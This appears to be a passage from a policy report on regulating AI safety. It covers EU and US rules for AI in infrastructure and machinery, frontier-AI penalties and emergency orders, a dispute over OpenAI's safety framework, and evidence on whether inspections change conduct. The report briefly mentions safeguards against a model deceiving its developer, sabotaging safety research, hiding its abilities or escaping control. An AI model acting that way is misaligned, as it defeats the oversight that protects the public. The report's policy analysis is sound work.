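AI used in critical infrastructure stays directly under the AI Act, but the requirements apply sixteen months later than planned. Software that regulates a city's gas pressure could hurt far more people than one robot arm, yet its provider assesses it without a notified body. Legislators initially limited outside assessment partly because certifiers had little experience with such systems, which was a fair reason for a temporary rule but is a weak reason to keep it.

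If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new requirements apply to that system, it can also keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A gas controller first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale years later. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

### The United States

A US factory can install the camera without approval from any US agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so its inspectors rely on rules about guarding machines and shutting off power during maintenance. They can also use the general duty clause of the 1970 workplace safety law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury.

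To prove a violation of the General Duty Clause, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. A robot arm that can hit someone is a recognised hazard, but an employer might argue that nobody knew the robot's camera failed to detect people in reflective vests. That argument would be weaker after a report of the first such accident was published, so the clause protects workers better once someone has already been hurt.

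OSHA mainly regulates employers. It may be able to cite an integrator (the company that assembles the robot, camera and controls) if its staff created the hazard on site, but not a model developer with no employees there.

In 1988 OSHA allowed sensors to start a mechanical power press when the worker's hands were clear, provided that a third party it recognised validated the installation. A 2004 review found that no organisation had ever taken on the work, so factories could not use the method. Legislators who want private verifiers for frontier models should check that some organisation is willing to do the work.

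### Justifying a change before making it

American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow OSHA's process safety management standard. Before changing the process, its equipment or its procedures, the operator must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The operator must also train the affected workers before restarting. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. In the EU, before making a change that could significantly affect major accident hazards, an operator must review its safety documents and tell the authority about any updates.

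Suppose a plant uses AI to adjust the temperature and feed of a chemical reactor, with a conventional SIL 2 system that shuts the reactor down if the pressure gets too high. If the AI lets the pressure rise too far once in ten years, and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred, an accident should happen about once in 1,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year.

If a new version makes the same mistake every month, the accident rate becomes roughly 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 per year, or one accident in about eight years. The shutdown system is unchanged but no longer gives enough protection. The operator should treat a new model version as a change that needs justification, even if the supplier calls it a routine update.

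American nuclear plants face a stricter version of this rule. The owner needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before making a change that meets any of eight criteria, such as causing a more than minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or creating the possibility of a new type of accident. It would be hard to rule out all eight for a neural network that decides when to shut down a reactor, but a program that helps staff search manuals would usually raise few of these concerns.

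Nuclear plants also use several independent channels, so that one failure doesn't disable the protection. Suppose a reactor shuts down when at least two of four channels detect danger, and each channel misses it 1% of the time. If the channels fail independently, at least three miss the danger, and the reactor fails to shut down, about four times in a million. If all four run the same network on similar data, one unusual signal could cause them all to miss the danger, and the chance that the reactor fails to shut down could be close to 1%. A second camera above the robot arm would have the same problem if it ran the same software as the first.

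Nuclear regulators have published plans and principles on AI but few, if any, binding rules specific to it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan describes levels of AI use, from software that gives people information to machines that act on their own. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators issued *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends building on existing nuclear standards, weighing the AI's autonomy against the consequences of failure, and designing the wider system to remain safe if the AI fails. The advice is sensible but doesn't specify how much evidence an operator would need.

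### When a factory connects a general-purpose model

Suppose the factory connects a general-purpose model to the robot's control system. Workers can type requests, and the model schedules jobs, changes settings and restarts the arm after a stop. If the model misreads a maintenance note and reduces the camera's protected zone from two metres to one, the arm could hit a worker even though the camera is working as configured.

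| Party | What it should document | What EU law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Known limitations, the exact version, and advance notice of updates | Information for companies that build the model into AI systems, but no assessment of this robot |
| Integrator | Every command the model may send, the worst result of each, and tests with that version | A risk assessment and technical file, if it makes or substantially modifies the machine |
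| Factory | Why it connected the model, who approved it, staff training, and a log of commands and near misses | A workplace risk assessment and safe equipment |

The integrator is normally responsible for how the parts work together. A robot arm on its own often counts as "partly completed machinery", so whoever combines it with the gripper, camera and controls becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine.

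Responsibility is less clear if the factory's own engineers add the model later. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that makes a "substantial modification" takes on a manufacturer's duties. A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or extra measures for stability or strength. The factory could argue that its existing camera was sufficient, so connecting the model required no new protective measures. It would still have its duties as an employer, but perhaps nobody would have to reassess the machine's design.

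Another gap arises when the developer updates the model without notice. The integrator has tested only the old version, and the factory may not know that anything has changed. The developer may never have known that its model controlled a robot.

The AI Act addresses part of this for systems directly under its high-risk rules. The provider of the gas controller and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. It is unclear how the rule would work for a developer that posts a model's weights online, since it may never deal with the companies that download them.

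The rule doesn't directly cover machinery, and it isn't among those the Commission must carry over by 2028. The Commission could try to include something similar, but it is amending a list of health and safety requirements for machines, which is an awkward place for duties on a model developer. Legislators should add the supplier agreement to the Machinery Regulation itself.

A new EU directive on product liability makes compensation easier to obtain. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. An injured worker who sues might therefore get logs that the machinery rules reserve for officials, provided somebody kept them.

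The factory can avoid much of the problem by designing the system carefully. The model could choose from a short list of approved jobs, while a separate conventional controller held the safety settings and rejected any command to change them. A worker outside the protected zone would press a physical button to restart the arm after a stop. The factory should also fix the model version by contract and repeat the integrator's tests before accepting a new one, as a chemical plant would before changing its process.

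## Penalties, orders and whether inspection changes conduct

California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of the state's frontier AI law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can already fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No one appears to have been fined under these rules yet.

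### Fines under the state laws

Both states punish the same four violations: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the safety framework, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework. The size of the fine depends on how serious the violation is.

Neither law specifies how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to review serious alerts within a day but reviews 40 late. A court might treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum fine of $1 million. If it counted each late review separately, the maximum would be $40 million in California and $118 million in New York. The New York State Senate's text sets a daily fine only for failing to register, so a developer could argue that legislators did not intend other fines to multiply.

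DIGIT can impose the registration fine itself, after giving the developer notice and a hearing. The fine is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, or $365,000 for a full year. DIGIT can also charge the developer an amount equal to any unpaid share of DIGIT's costs, so a developer would not save money by staying off the register.

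Only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines. New York's Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, although someone harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product. In California, an employee who blows the whistle can sue the developer for retaliation and recover legal fees. All other enforcement depends on the attorney general's office, which also handles consumer fraud, antitrust and many other matters.

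New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on 17 November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes. She has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it and is still hiring staff. The unit will need evidence from DIGIT, which receives the incident reports. DIGIT must consider sending those reports to the attorney general but is not required to send them.

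Neither state's frontier law expressly lets officials stop a model's release. Attorneys general have general powers to seek injunctions against unlawful business practices, and a judge might grant one ordering a developer to publish a missing framework. Nobody has tried to use these powers to block a model.

### Fines and recalls in the EU

The European Commission can itself fine providers of general-purpose AI models, and they can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaking the AI Act's rules for these models, giving false information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a corrective measure.

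Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request can still face the fine. Withdrawal works well for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off European customers within minutes, but it works badly once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, because the developer cannot delete their copies.

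Industrial firms face national authorities instead. From December 2027, the provider of an AI system that controls a city's gas pressure could be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

### Emergency orders

The federal bills would let officials act before any harm occurs. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. ARI's blueprint covers the same issues but would involve a court much earlier.

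| | FRONTIER Act, July text | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | The Commerce Secretary | Senior officials whose posts the statute names |
| What it can stop | Development, release or internal use | The same, and it can recall a model already in service |
| How long the first order lasts | Up to 45 days | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| What happens next | A final order for 90 days, which the Secretary can renew | The order stays in force while the court decides, up to a fixed limit |
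| When a judge reviews it | After the final order, except on constitutional claims | As soon as the government seeks the extension |
| Test in court | Whether the order is arbitrary or unlawful | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |

Under the FRONTIER text, a developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) notes that the Secretary has to justify the order at this hearing. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department reviews its own decision. A developer given a mistaken order could lose more than a month before reaching a judge.

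ARI's 72-hour deadline offers better protection against a mistaken or political order, but it gives the government only that long to prepare a case about a model its lawyers may never have seen. Examiners already working inside the company could supply the evidence quickly, but an agency that relied on the developer's quarterly reports probably could not.

The FRONTIER order would also cover compressed or merged versions of the model and, by default, later models that the developer trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could train a smaller model on the banned model's outputs and release it under a new name.

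A company that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Other breaches of the bill carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The SAFE AI Act outline also includes civil penalties and what the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

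None of these bills is law, and the White House accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. But the administration may already be stopping releases. ARI wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### The first alleged violation

California's law had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

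OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the company's first to reach the "High" cybersecurity risk level in its framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

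OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It said it had no definitive test for the ability, so it had relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. It also accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

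The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any action since. If it sued, it would first have to persuade a judge that its reading of the framework was correct. OpenAI wrote the document and could have clarified it before the release, so there is good reason to read ambiguous wording against the company. But such a rule would also encourage developers to write "may" wherever they now write "will".

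The watchdog had only public documents. An inspector could have asked for the minutes of the release decision to see whether OpenAI's staff had interpreted the framework this way before anyone complained. If they had, the company's explanation would be much more convincing.

Enforcement of comparable European laws has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, now part of SpaceX, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, two years after it opened the investigation. The case concerned matters such as misleading blue ticks and a poor advertising archive, which are far easier to judge than whether a model might escape its developer's control. The Commission's power to fine model providers dates only from August 2026, so the lack of a case so far is weak evidence of how it will use that power.

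### State and federal authority

A company can also challenge the law itself. xAI sued Colorado over an AI law that covered decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. On 27 April 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing it while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. Governor Jared Polis signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that enforcement was still on hold. The Colorado law did not deal with catastrophic risk, but the case shows that a developer can delay enforcement for months before any official proposes a fine.

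The federal government has sided with the developers in this argument. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

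Congress could override state laws directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have done so for three years. State attorneys general could still have pursued developers under it, but the federal government could have frozen and overridden any state lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A federal administration that wanted to protect a developer could have sued it, taken over the case and settled for very little.

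The July FRONTIER text went further and would have overridden any "new substantive obligations" that states placed on AI developers over the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan's revision drops this override. Under the July text, states could have kept general laws on fraud and consumer protection, as well as rules on child protection, sales to state agencies and companies that use AI. It is unclear whether the word "new" would have exempted duties that existed before the bill passed, and developers would have argued that it did not.

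The override would also have taken effect immediately, while most federal duties on developers would have begun about a year after enactment. During that year, California would apparently have lost the power to fine a developer for ignoring its framework, and no federal official would have had it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

ARI suggests a better arrangement. Compliance with a federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Companies would avoid filing two versions of the same report, and states could still set stricter requirements. Several authorities could punish the same false statement, as they already can under US consumer law.

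### What a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to analyse deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will follow a rule if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

If the chance of punishment is 10%, a $1 million fine deters only violations that would gain the company less than $100,000. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

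Suppose a developer of that size could release a new model a week early by skipping some tests, and the model would raise its revenue by 5%. The extra week would bring in about $65 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were 10%, the state would need a fine of about $650 million to deter it.

The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but it depends on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A full year at that rate would produce turnover of $5.6 billion and a maximum fine of $168 million. At the 2026 rate, annual turnover would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. For a company growing this fast, the maximum can therefore be far too low by the time the Commission imposes a fine.

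| Sanction | Cost to the company | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU maximum on turnover of $5.6 billion | $168 million | $16.8 million |
| Loss of a $200 million government contract | Up to $200 million | $20 million |
| A 30-day halt that costs a tenth of revenue | About $554 million | $55 million |
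| EU maximum on turnover of $68 billion | About $2 billion | $204 million |

The contract in the table is the same size as those the Pentagon announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A company that lost such a contract would lose less in profit than in revenue, but other customers might leave too. Federal agencies can also bar a dishonest contractor from new contracts, usually for up to three years. A ban would severely threaten SpaceX, which depends heavily on government launches. No law makes breaching a safety framework automatic grounds for a ban.

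Halting a release costs the developer so much because the loss grows every day, as Boeing found when the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX. A halt also prevents the harm, whereas a fine comes after it. But the estimate assumes customers would leave or spend less during the halt. If they waited a month for the new model instead, the developer would lose much less.

The same figures show a weakness in the FRONTIER penalty. A tenth of Anthropic's revenue is about $18.5 million a day, so a company in the same position could release a banned model, pay a single $10 million daily penalty and still come out ahead. The threat of prison and a court injunction would have to provide most of the deterrence.

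Becker's rule leaves out several reasons to comply. Managers may follow the law because they think they should, or because a violation would embarrass them in front of staff and customers. A proven violation could also help injured people win damages. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* calls the penalties in the US laws small but notes that such damages would be separate. For a listed company, news of an investigation might cost shareholders far more than the fine.

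Singer and colleagues explain that California legislators wanted the law to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, as well as to deter violations. A modest fine may be enough to get a developer to publish a document it has already written, but it is too small to make a developer delay a valuable model, as following a framework will sometimes require.

Anthropic has itself proposed civil penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. This would be clearly better than a fixed amount. Legislators should use recent revenue, perhaps from the last four quarters, to avoid the delay in the EU's formula.

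Inspection affects the chance of punishment. If inspectors raise that chance from 10% to 50%, a $168 million fine deters gains of up to $84 million instead of $16.8 million. But a $1 million fine cannot deter a gain of more than $1 million, however thorough the inspectors are.

### Random inspections in California

The best evidence that inspections can change conduct comes from workplace safety. California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not.

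The random choice matters because agencies usually inspect a workplace after an accident or complaint, and injuries might then fall simply because the previous year was unusually bad. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims rather than using employers' own injury logs, since an inspection can prompt an employer to record injuries it used to ignore.

Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower injury costs. Each inspection saved an estimated $355,000 in medical costs and lost pay over five years. Inspected firms showed no sign of losing jobs or sales, or of being more likely to close.

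The study measured the effect of an inspection as a whole. Inspectors point out hazards, order repairs and impose fines, and a visit may also make managers pay more attention to safety. Amelia Haviland and colleagues tried to separate the effect of fines in a 2012 study of Pennsylvania manufacturers. Inspections that led to fines reduced injuries by 19% to 24% a year over the next two years, while inspections without fines had no clear effect. This evidence is weaker, because inspectors impose fines where they find hazards, and those workplaces have the most room to improve.

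### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

Doubling inspections achieved little in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, who also ran the experiment on auditors' pay, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 industrial plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how the regulator raised inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants from about 1.4 visits a year to about 3.1. The regulator could not direct these extra visits to the plants it suspected most.

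Plants in that group complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the rest. The researchers attribute this mainly to how plants were chosen for inspection. When the regulator chose, it visited half of all plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. Random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

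Penalties also explain some of the result. The regulator could not impose ordinary fines. It could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water, but it generally kept these measures for the worst cases. A plant moderately over the limit could therefore expect a warning letter after an extra visit, and perhaps another letter after the next visit.

The two experiments are consistent. In California, a random visit often reached a workplace that would otherwise have had none that year, and the inspector could require cheap repairs. In Gujarat, the extra visits supplemented a system that already concentrated on the dirtiest plants. The first inspection of a neglected site is probably worth more than the third inspection of one that officials already consider fairly clean.

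### How far these results apply to AI developers

Nobody has yet inspected frontier developers often enough to measure the effect on their conduct. Some conditions that made inspections useful elsewhere exist at these companies, but several important ones do not.

| Condition | Factories and workplaces | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults an inspector can point to | Unguarded machines, smoke above a legal limit | Skipped approvals, ignored alerts and excessive permissions, but not every flaw in a model |
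| A standard the firm did not write | Yes | Partly in the EU, hardly at all in the US states |
| Power to order a repair | Yes | Yes in the EU, only indirectly in the states |
| A range of penalties | Fines in California, mostly closure in Gujarat | Small fines in the states, fines and withdrawal in the EU |
| A frequent outcome to measure | Injuries and pollution | Near misses, since catastrophes are rare |
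| Number of sites | Hundreds | About six leading companies |

Developers have had few outside visits, so the California result gives some reason to expect that a first inspection would find cheap improvements. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring after three weeks, which supports this. But fixing a gap in monitoring may cost very little, while delaying a model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither experiment tested whether an inspection would persuade a company to give up that much money.

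A regulator could visit six developers every year, so it would mostly avoid Gujarat's problem of choosing which plants to visit. It would still have to choose which teams and records to examine within each company. Inspectors should use incident reports and whistleblowers' tips to find the riskiest work, and make some checks at random so that a company cannot predict where they will look.

Gujarat also shows why a regulator needs penalties between a letter and a shutdown. If the only penalty beyond a letter were a recall, an official would hesitate to recall a model that hospitals and banks relied on over a late test. Daily fines, a required outside monitor or a temporary limit on internal use would be easier to apply to an ordinary breach.

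Six companies are too few for an experiment like those in California or Gujarat. If a regulator chose three of the six at random for inspection, there would be 20 possible groups. Even if inspections had no effect, the three inspected companies would have a one-in-20 chance of all doing better than the other three. A less clear-cut result would be almost impossible to distinguish from luck.

A regulator could run the experiment inside the companies instead. Suppose each of the six had 40 teams that used AI agents. Inspectors could visit 20 randomly chosen teams in each company. Three months later, they could compare how often the 120 inspected teams and the 120 others had given an agent new permissions without the required review. The comparison would probably understate the benefit, because inspected teams would warn the others what to fix.
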